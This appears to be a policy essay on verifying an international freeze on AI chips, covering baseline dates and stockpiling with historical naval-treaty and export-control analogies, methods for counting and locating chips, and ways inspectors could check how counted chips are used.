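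The main advantage of dismantling AI chips and the production lines that make them would be a longer breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and other governments would probably notice. They still prefer to keep the chips under inspection, because they value what existing models can do and believe that monitoring can work. Dismantling the production lines would also do harm outside AI, since some of them make processors for phones.

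Ordinary computers would remain, but they are a poor substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers linked together, which no government could arrange secretly. If there were ten times as many devices, the share would fall to 0.5–1%.

Chips that escaped destruction would be a bigger worry. A hidden stock of 100,000 leading chips would be less than 1% of the world's AI compute today, and its owner would be far behind the large American companies. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same stock might be the largest in the world, and Fithian estimates that it would be nearly enough to train another GPT-6 Astra within about half a year.

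## Setting the baseline date without setting off stockpiling

A freeze on chips needs a baseline date, and buyers will probably learn that date in advance. If a government learns in March that its December holdings will set its limit for years, it has nine months to buy more chips. A badly chosen date could therefore increase the stock that the freeze is meant to limit.

### Why an announcement can speed up buying

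Most AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that enters a freeze with a million H100-equivalents is allowed to replace them as they wear out. Each chip it buys just before the baseline date therefore gives it a lasting right to own one. That right could be worth more than the chip, because nobody can buy such a right after that date.

Fixing the total in advance doesn't prevent stockpiling if countries divide it in proportion to what they hold. Suppose the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents, China has 2 million, and they agree on a joint cap of 16 million. If neither buys more, China's quota is 2 million. If China alone buys another million, it owns 3 million of the combined 17 million, and its quota rises to 2.8 million. If the United States then buys 7 million, China's quota falls back to 2 million. The two countries have now paid for 8 million H100-equivalents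 that they aren't allowed to use.

Some buyers would want unrecorded chips, which become more valuable when a cap makes legal computing power scarce. Barnett warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile compute beforehand to hide some capability. Changing the baseline date does not reduce this motive.

A rush would still require buyers to believe that the cap is coming, and their late purchases would have to count towards the limit or be easy to hide. Factories would also have to be able to make more AI chips than they otherwise would. That is doubtful, since supply was already becoming the tightest limit on growth in 2026 and new plants take years to build. A six-month rush would probably raise prices and shift chips to the richest buyers more than it would enlarge the world's stock. At the current growth rate, that stock would rise by about 60% in six months without any rush.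 An expected cap could even discourage buying if companies thought they would have to scrap some of their chips.

When the conditions hold, the effect can be large, as the rush of nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium showed.

### The Washington Naval Conference

In July 1921 the United States invited the main naval powers to discuss limits on their fleets. The United States and Japan were in the middle of huge building programmes, and Britain could hardly afford to compete. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, kept his numbers secret until he opened the conference on 12 November, when he proposed that everyone stop building battleships and battlecruisers, start no new ones for ten years, and scrap nearly all those under construction.

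Hughes argued that any attempt to regulate the competition would fail, because one country's programme always led to another's. The full text lists the ships each country would lose (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). The American share was the largest. The United States would give up 30 ships, including 15 unfinished ones on which it had already spent $332 million, according to Salmond's report as New Zealand's delegate, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922).

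Hughes based the shares on existing strength, measured by tonnage. The Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* explains that a half-built ship counted as half its size. This probably helped the United States, which had the most ships under construction. The result was 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), Japan wanted more than 60% because it had calculated that it needed 70% of either rival's strength to win in the western Pacific. Hughes replied that Japan's existing strength was really nearer 50%, in a telegram published by the US State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He added that letting countries claim more because of their national needs would return them to competitive building.

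Japan eventually accepted the ratio in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of that region, as Naval Gazing recounts. But it refused to give up the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed the ship for scrapping as "launched", meaning afloat but unfinished. Japan pointed out that *Mutsu* had entered service on 24 October, less than three weeks before his speech. Japanese schoolchildren had also donated money towards it.

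Keeping *Mutsu* would have given Japan two battleships designed after the 1916 Battle of Jutland, which had taught designers a great deal, while the United States and Britain had one each. On 12 December, Hughes told the British and Japanese chief delegates that the United States and Britain would then have to build more battleships. The naval history site Navy General Board describes three days of bargaining, in which Hughes wanted to finish two American ships. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, asked for two very large new ones because the newest British ship, *Hood*, was only a partly modernised older design. Hughes limited these to 35,000 tons each. The table compares the opening proposal with the treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

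| Country | Ships in Hughes's proposal | Ships after the exchange | Modern ships added | Older ships given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 18 | *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, both nearly finished | 2 |
| Britain | 22 | 20 | 2, not yet begun | 4 |
| Japan | 10 | 10 | *Mutsu* | 1 |

The argument over one ship raised the number of the most modern battleships from three to eight, although the total fell by two. Salmond was delighted. According to the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, he told reporters that Britain could now build two ships it previously had no right to build, and that the work would reduce unemployment in the shipyards.

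There is little sign that the invitation made anyone build faster. In February 1921, months before it went out, a British minister already expected Japan to finish *Mutsu* by the middle of the year, according to Hansard (1921), the record of Parliament, so the ship was, if anything, late. Britain's behaviour looks more like the announcement effect. Navy General Board says that Britain formally ordered four battlecruisers a few weeks before the conference only as bargaining chips, and that its Treasury had no intention of paying for them. Hughes's proposal listed them among Britain's sacrifices. If this account is right, Britain got credit for giving up ships it had only ordered.

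Battleships suited this kind of deal because they took years to build and could not be hidden, so the fleets hardly changed during three months of talks. But the world's stock of AI compute grows by about 27% in three months, and disputes over what counts as finished would involve thousands of data-centre halls instead of one ship.

### Chinese orders ahead of American export controls

American export controls give the best evidence on how AI companies behave when they expect to lose access to chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened its rules in October 2023, and it became the most advanced AI chip the company could legally sell there. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 for the possibility that Washington would block the H20 too. They aimed to acquire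 one million H20s.

Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (2025) puts orders from three Chinese tech companies at $12 billion. Several billion dollars' worth had arrived before Washington cut off shipments in April, but it was unclear whether Nvidia had delivered the rest.

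Chinese firms probably bought chips both to meet demand and because they feared a ban, but nobody outside the companies can say how many chips each motive accounts for. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* cites an earlier Reuters report that linked the surge to demand for DeepSeek's cheap models. Those models became popular only in early 2025, so they don't explain preparations that began the year before. A million H20s would add only about 150,000 H100-equivalents, because the H20 performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations as an H100. That is less than a tenth of the computing power China had at the end of 2025, although the H20's large memory makes it better at running models than this measure implies.

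Chinese firms also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024, according to TechNode's *Huawei and Baidu stockpile Samsung HBM chips as US export restrictions loom* (2024), published on 7 August. Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024) shows that the US government was still preparing its restrictions on 27 November, partly because it had hoped that Japan and the Netherlands would impose their own. Buyers therefore had almost four months of public warning before the final rules, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says restricted sales of this memory to all of China.

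Stored memory chips are a particular problem for a freeze because a company that has them can keep assembling AI chips after the baseline date. A count of finished chips would miss this stock. Hughes anticipated the same problem with ships, and his proposal prohibited countries from making hulls, engines or guns for a replacement ship before they had authorised the ship.

Export controls are an imperfect guide to a cap. They affected one country, so suppliers could send it chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Under a worldwide cap, everyone would compete for the same output. A buyer facing export controls could also expect to use its stockpile freely, without foreign inspectors. But a cap based on holdings would give buyers a new reason to stockpile, because a larger stock would bring a higher legal limit.

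### Ways to weaken the incentive

Negotiators could give credit for unfinished projects, as Hughes did when he counted part-built ships in the ratio and then proposed to scrap them. A country didn't have to finish a ship to benefit from having started it. A half-built data centre could likewise add to its owner's share even if construction stopped. But an order costs much less than a chip. Britain's four battlecruisers show how a government could inflate its claim, and the H20 orders show how far orders can exceed deliveries. Counting only non-refundable payments already made would help, but a state that controls both the buyer and the seller could still fake them.

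If the baseline date came before the announcement, purchases made after it would not raise anyone's limit. Hughes tried this for smaller warships. His plan let countries finish those they had begun by 11 November 1921, the day before he spoke, so nobody could start one in response. That part of the plan failed because Britain refused to limit its cruisers and destroyers while other countries could build submarines, not because of the date.

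Backdating by a day would be easy for chips too, but a longer period would be harder. At present growth rates, a baseline six months in the past would put almost 40% of today's chips above the limit, and one a year in the past would put about 60% above it. Their owners would fight the rule and have a new reason to hide chips. Letting them put the surplus into sealed storage, instead of destroying it, might persuade more of them to declare it.

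Governments could also promise now that any future cap will count only holdings at the end of 2025. They would give up nothing today by promising this, and buyers who believed it would not expect new chips to increase their allowance. But buyers might doubt that the date would hold. Japan's success in keeping the battleship *Mutsu* under the Washington Naval Treaty shows how hard it is to exclude a valuable asset once a country has it, and China would be unlikely to accept a date chosen by a country that was far ahead at the time. The parties would also have to reconstruct what each of them held on that date, and the best public estimates are uncertain by a factor of two.

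An immediate standstill would leave no time to stockpile, because chip makers would stop deliveries on the day governments announced the talks, and that day would also be the baseline. But a standstill is itself a freeze, with all the risks of cheating that come before inspectors are in place. Even Hughes didn't get one immediately. An American shipyard launched the *West Virginia* a week after his speech, and he later chose to save it instead of its sister ship *Washington* because more money had been spent on it. If governments negotiated a standstill in public for months, the negotiations would themselves warn buyers and give them time to stockpile. The United States and China would have to prepare it quietly and announce it together, which would be hard for two governments that have not yet discussed quantities.

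Governments could create a hardware registry first, before anything depends on the numbers reported. Barnett recommends that governments make companies report their hardware stockpiles and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. That would help even if no cap followed, and the records could later be used to choose a baseline. But companies can guess what a registry is for. They will want to overstate their holdings if they expect a limit based on them, and understate them if they expect cuts or seizures. Inspectors can catch overstatement by asking to see the chips, but to catch understatement they have to find undeclared chips.

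Governments could also reward owners who declare early, for example by letting only declared chips count towards a limit or qualify for repairs and replacements. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It applies a similar idea to countries. Members could make and hold chips under monitoring, while non-members could not buy them and might also lose the right to rent them. The reward could backfire if a country joined, built up its own chip industry and then left.

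Such rewards would appeal to commercial cloud companies, which need repairs and customers, but would do little to attract a military that wants secret capacity. Owners of smuggled chips would be even harder to persuade. China may have several hundred thousand H100-equivalents of these chips, and their owners won't come forward unless Washington promises not to punish the sellers. If smugglers expected that promise, they would have a strong reason to bring in more chips before the deadline. An amnesty would therefore have to cover only chips that arrived before anyone proposed it, but there is rarely a reliable record of when a smuggled chip arrived.

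## Counting and locating the chips that already exist

A freeze on chips has to start from a list of what each country holds. Each government would declare its chips, and the others would check that the declaration is correct, meaning every chip on it is where the government says it is, and complete, meaning no chips have been left off. Both terms come from nuclear inspections, where completeness has always been harder to establish than correctness.

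Inspectors can check a declaration's correctness mostly by sampling. Suppose a country declares two million AI chips by serial number, and 1% of the entries are false. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random and check them in person, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99^300). The chance would be almost the same for a list of twenty million.

Inspectors have no list of sites to sample from when they check whether all chips have been declared. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. If one of 30,000 contains an undeclared cluster and inspectors visit 300 at random, they have a 1% chance of finding it. The cluster may also be in a building that isn't classed as a data centre. Inspectors therefore need clues about where to look.

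### What nuclear inspectors ran into

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material, which said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the reprocessing plant and analysed the dust. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio between them shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. The IAEA knew the declaration was incomplete, but not whether grams or kilograms were missing. It asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

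South Africa had joined the treaty in 1991 after secretly dismantling six bombs. Inspectors compared the uranium that went into its pilot enrichment plant with what came out, and the figures didn't match at first. But South Africa let them visit any site, talk to former staff and read the plant's old operating records. In 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a missing stock, which was about as strong a conclusion as it could reach, even though the government wanted to be believed.

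Honest accounts can also have large gaps. The United States could not account for 2.8 tonnes of plutonium, about 2.5% of all it had made or acquired.

Sales records make chips easier to account for than plutonium, but chips leave fewer traces. Dust at North Korea's plant showed evidence of undeclared work, but a declared data centre contains no trace of chips its owner installed elsewhere.

### Production and sales records

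The obvious method is to subtract the chips whose owners are known from the number the factories made. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, researchers traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners, and smaller companies and unknown buyers had the remaining 3.4 million. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that more work could trace most of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced, or 5% of the total.

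Governments should get better counts, because they can order chip makers to disclose their sales records. Scher and colleagues point out that even a classified government project probably bought its chips from an ordinary supplier at some stage. They suggest protecting commercial secrets by having foreign inspectors check only samples of the sales data and leaving the full records to domestic authorities.

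Sales records can name the wrong customer. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). The manufacturer could have counted every die correctly without knowing that Huawei had them.

Chinese factories pose a separate problem because foreign governments would have to trust their records or send auditors. Some dies on every silicon wafer are faulty, so a factory could hide working dies by reporting them as faulty. If it makes a million dies and reports that 60% work when 65% do, it has 50,000 working dies that don't appear in its sales records. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the testing and count the scrap.

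### Customs and financial trails

After a chip's first sale, investigators can trace it through shipping documents, payments and company registrations. They can also compare a company's imports with the number of chips found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing processors may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners are hard to identify and may have ties to China.

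Trade records alone reveal only a small share of chip smuggling. C4ADS used these records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted almost 200 times as much, $2.5 billion worth, in a single scheme.

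Military purchases also leave records. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced the supply of restricted Nvidia chips through a network of 374 companies (Costello, 2026). Many of the notices openly named the Nvidia product. This is surprisingly good evidence for outsiders, but a notice doesn't show where the chips went, and China could stop publishing such notices once inspectors began to rely on them.

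Nobody knows what share of smuggling these methods reveal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up indictments and press investigations to reach almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its detection rate is a guess, ranging from 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, and based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 300,000 by the two extremes gives a total of 3 million or 375,000, before any correction for false or exaggerated allegations.

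As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the trade from evidence on resale, by multiplying the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 from the evidence on diversion. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are wide, and the two methods draw on some of the same cases.

### Satellites and electricity

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the building has to get rid of. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts but fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers on a building that small are suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

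The signs become weaker as clusters get smaller. The table combines the physical descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU* with the registration schedule and training times in the MIRI draft treaty. The last column shows how long a cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for new models.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Registration in the MIRI draft | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
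|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large site with its own power lines | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | Day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | Under 0.02 MW | None | Year 2 | 2 years |

The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from one open-source program for classifying satellite images, which recognised every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that active concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret.

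Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all the smelters, in case someone has refitted one to hold chips. Inspections would be practical for a few hundred large sites, but not for the millions of mid-sized commercial customers for whom a load of 0.1 megawatts is ordinary.

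Open-source work also depends on how much paperwork a country publishes. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's staff combine satellite pictures with building permits and local legal documents. Much less of this material is available for China. In early 2025, Epoch AI's database of computing clusters covered 10–20% of the world's computing power. It included 20–37% of the world's H100s but only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Epoch AI describes its coverage of Chinese companies as particularly poor. A public map would therefore be much more useful to China for checking American declarations than to the United States for checking Chinese ones.

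### Inspectors, location checks and informants

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes low-tech inspections in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Once inside, inspectors could not mistake a large data centre for anything else. But routine visits mainly test whether the information about declared sites is correct, rather than whether the list is complete, because inspectors go to the sites on the list.

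To test completeness, inspectors need the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice, called a challenge inspection. Military bases are the hardest case, because a government can have good reasons to keep foreigners out even if it has no hidden chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in the first 25 years. In the MIRI draft, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves these inspections by consensus. Read literally, that would let either country block a visit to its own bases.

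A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is still in the region, but not which building it is in.

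Location checks are better for keeping a list of chips up to date than for completing it. A chip that its owner has switched off won't respond, and a government that extracted a chip's secret key could respond from another computer. Scher and colleagues note that existing chips would also need new firmware (their built-in software), which owners could decline to install. They think engineers need another two to five years to make such mechanisms withstand a capable state. Refitting old chips might then take one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

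People may be the best source of information about small sites. A secret cluster needs technicians, electricians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 H100s, a size at which satellites and power data are no help. That seems optimistic for China, where an informant would risk a long prison sentence and foreign inspectors could offer little protection.

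Informants make it harder to hide chips by scattering them across many sites. Suppose a government splits 300,000 H100-equivalents among 300 sites, each with a 1% chance of discovery. If the risks are independent, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one site. One discovery can also expose the rest, because the sites may share suppliers, staff or bank accounts. Using fewer sites would mean fewer potential informants, but each site would be larger and easier to see from above.

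### Gathering the chips together

The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to move its clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. The country would then update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

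Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a country couldn't write off good chips as scrap.

These rules make violations much easier to prove. Inspectors who found 500 chips in an undeclared warehouse or on an unannounced lorry could prove a violation without showing what the chips were for.

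The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register everything above 16 H100-equivalents. That looks too short, because the schedule in the appendix runs into the second year for the smallest clusters. The appendix starts with the largest sites because they are the easiest to find and can train a forbidden model soonest. This order makes sense, but it gives owners of smaller clusters time to hide them. Under the draft, intelligence agencies would start looking for clusters before the agreement took effect. Governments could also offer to buy chips or subsidise electricity at declared sites.

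### Plan A's 98.5%

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, largely because most are in enormous data centres. Kokotajlo said in a July interview, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could easily declare.

The project's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI compute China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The estimate, given with 80% confidence, is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The upper end is close to the 1.5% that the 98.5% figure leaves unaccounted for, so that figure is a cautious reading of the model. However, nobody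 has tested the model by hiding chips and trying to find them.

The estimate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the supplement's range is a share of the world's compute, not China's. If China holds about a tenth of the total, 1.4% of the world's chips is about 14% of China's. Astral Codex Ten misreads the range as a share of China's own chips and concludes that at least 98.5% of them would be at monitored sites.

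Smuggling adds to the doubt, because the median estimate of chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share expected to be missed under Plan A. Many of these chips are probably in commercial data centres where the Chinese government could find them fairly easily, but it might not declare them all. China could also start preparing more than a year ahead.

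Plan A allows for some hidden chips on the assumption that they will be too few to matter. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has around 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. The covert project would have one two-hundredth of everyone else's research compute, and the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

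Some readers found this hard to believe, since the leading companies in the scenario are only about a year from superintelligence when they pause. Plan A also requires them to publish their research, which the covert project could copy. The AI Futures Project replies that compute is the main driver of progress and doesn't leak the way algorithms do, so it wants most later progress to come from larger computers. It also says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

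The scenario gives such a project less than a 10% chance of victory and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain anyway because the deal would slow the United States, but China would get that benefit by complying, without the risk of being caught. A better reason to hide chips would be insurance, in case the Americans were hiding some too.

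### How much a small missing share could do

The hidden stock is the missing share multiplied by the total, so if inspectors miss 1.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, 300,000 remain hidden. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the hidden chips run at 40% of that rate for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform:

300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10^27 FLOP

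That is about twice the compute of Grok 4 and a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit. The hidden chips would pass that limit in less than two and a half hours. The calculation assumes the chips can work as one cluster, which would be hard if their owner had scattered them to avoid discovery.

Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles twice, to 80 million, which would take about a year and a half at the current rate. The result depends on whether inspectors track the new chips.

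| Situation | Total stock | Hidden stock | Hidden share | Compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 million | 300,000 | 1.5% | 1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Two doublings, 1.5% of new chips also missing | 80 million | 1.2 million | 1.5% | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Two doublings, all new chips tracked | 80 million | 300,000 | 0.4% | 1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Freeze at today's level | 20 million | 300,000 | 1.5% | 1 × 10^27 FLOP |

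If the total stock of chips doubles twice and all the new chips are tracked, as many chips stay hidden as under a freeze, but they matter only a quarter as much relative to the rest. At the end of 2025, the 300,000 hidden chips would have equaled about 18% of the compute OpenAI was using. If OpenAI's compute also doubled twice, that share would fall to about 4%.

Whether the number of unmonitored chips or their share of all chips matters more depends on the danger. Scher and colleagues argue for the absolute number, because a hidden cluster big enough to train a catastrophic model is just as dangerous however many chips everyone else has. On that view, adding monitored chips doesn't help. If the danger is that a cheater will overtake its rivals, the share matters more, and growth under inspection is safer than a freeze. A government worried about both would want to minimize hidden chips before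 deciding whether to let the declared stock grow.

On either view, inspectors need to start tracking new chips early. If the total stock grows 2.6-fold in the next year and 1.5% of the new chips go missing, the hidden stock gains 480,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than it held at the start. A handful of plants make nearly all of these chips, so governments could start recording where each chip goes before they agree on a freeze.

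## Checking how counted chips are used before purpose-built tools are ready

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they still have to find out what it is doing. Training and running models use largely the same hardware, so a visitor to a data centre can't see which is happening. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. That is plausible if the operator cooperates, but if a government is determined to cheat, inspectors today could be sure only about chips that are switched off.

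*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible checks into six layers. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips run. Recorders on network cables could copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in theory verify an agreement by itself, and several together would cover one another's gaps. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would expose it 88% of the time. But whistleblowing and interviews might not fail independently, since staff too loyal to report a violation would probably keep quiet about it in interviews too.

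Baker and colleagues think that the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. The table lists the main methods in rough order of readiness.

| Method | Ready | Cost to ordinary inference | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Now | Total, for those chips | Number and type of chips |
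| Inspectors inside laboratories | Now | Very small | Nearly everything |
| Slower links between racks | Within a year | Small for text, severe for video | Almost nothing |
| Traffic recorders and re-runs | One or two years | Equipment, ideally under 10% of the hardware's cost | Little, if the checking room is secure |
| Power sensors | One or two years | Very small | How the chips' activity varies |
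| Memory wipes | One or two years | From under an hour to more than a day per wipe | Almost nothing |
| Security built into chips | Several years | Probably small, after replacing old chips | Little, if the security holds |
| Cryptographic proofs | Uncertain | Heavy computation for each sample | Very little |

### Chips that are switched off

Inspectors can watch staff disconnect the power to a hall of AI chips, then seal the connections and leave cameras and electricity meters behind. Chips that draw no power aren't training anything, and inspectors can confirm this without examining any software. *How to Catch a GPU* and the MIRI draft treaty both treat shutting off the power as the fallback wherever other methods leave doubt. A shutdown is easier when the chips are in a few monitored buildings, because the operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point.

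The drawback is that switched-off chips do no useful work. Switching off only some of them doesn't show how the rest are used. If OpenAI shut down the half of its compute that it uses for research, the half that serves customers could still train models. But a partial shutdown does limit total computation to what the remaining chips can do, and inspectors can check that limit. Negotiators could therefore have a verified cap on active compute at declared sites almost immediately, but not a verified ban on training.

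### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Inspectors can find out what running chips are used for by reading the companies' own records of computing jobs. Under the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers describes, inspectors would start with the largest jobs and check whether they were research into more capable models. They could open a job's code, read the team's messages about it and ask the engineers what it was for. A colleague at the data centre could confirm that the hardware matched the log. AI agents, either the company's own or ones the inspectors trusted, would search the remaining records and flag anything suspicious. The inspectors would see roughly what the company's head of security sees, but couldn't stop a job themselves.

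A modest team could look at every large job. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would take 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% of their rated speed, so Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents could complete at most about 1,200 such runs a month.

Inspectors inside a company can also check compliance with rules about what computing is used for, which power meters can't do. AI Frontiers suggests limiting how long AI agents may work without a human and forbidding them to start training runs. Governments could also allow post-training that makes a model safer but ban any that makes it much more capable. Inspectors would then test the model before and after post-training and check which skills the training data was meant to improve.

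Customers would hardly notice any of this, but the companies would expose their code, research plans and perhaps their users' conversations. Governments would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors see military work. AI Frontiers points to banks and nuclear power stations, where inspectors already question staff and examine equipment, but it cites no trial of such inspections between rival states. The inspected company also keeps the logs, so if its government were behind the cheating, the inspectors would depend partly on the cheater's records. Their best protection is that many employees would have to keep telling inspectors the same false story in person.

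The method is also incomplete, because inspectors at the five largest American developers would see at most half of the world's active chips. Cloud providers have thousands of other customers with their own secrets, and few would let a foreign inspector read their messages.

### Slower links between racks

Checks that expose fewer secrets need new equipment in the data centre. Plan A relies on such equipment. Friedman objects that the equipment would have to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, and that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet.

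Slower network links are the simplest retrofit. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while racks running a finished model mostly receive questions and send back text. Inspectors could therefore have the fast cables between racks removed and install devices that limit traffic on the rest. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that governments could do both securely with a year's notice.

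The fast cables carry about 400 gigabytes a second. At one byte per weight, a full update to a model with a trillion weights would take 2.5 seconds at that speed, almost three hours at 100 megabytes a second (a typical internet speed), and 116 days at the proposed limit of 100 kilobytes a second.

Text needs little capacity. Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month. Spread over some 30,000 racks, that is around 20 kilobytes a second per rack, a fifth of the limit. Video would not fit, though, and loading a new trillion-weight model would take 116 days unless inspectors opened a faster channel for approved models.

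Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the operator's business. But a speed limit slows training without identifying it, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. MIRI warns that such progress makes indirect checks hard to rely on. A limit set today might therefore need tightening within a year or two, and each tightening would leave less room for legitimate traffic.

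### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

Network recorders would let inspectors check the work itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting one on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a complete system built around these recorders:

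1. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable, and the recorder turns each stretch of data into a short code called a hash. Changing even one letter of the data would change the hash.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, which don't reveal the data. The operator keeps the original data, or a means of reproducing it, in the building.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed checking room on the site.
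4. Computers in that room run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. The inspectors receive little more than a pass or a fail.

Neither country would trust a checking computer built by the other. Cankaya proposes installing at least three, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and releasing a result only if their results match. The operator can also compare everything that leaves the room with its own calculation, so a dishonest inspector would have trouble smuggling out a trade secret.

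Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya still lists manufacturing at scale as an open problem and calls for a first demonstration on inference alone.

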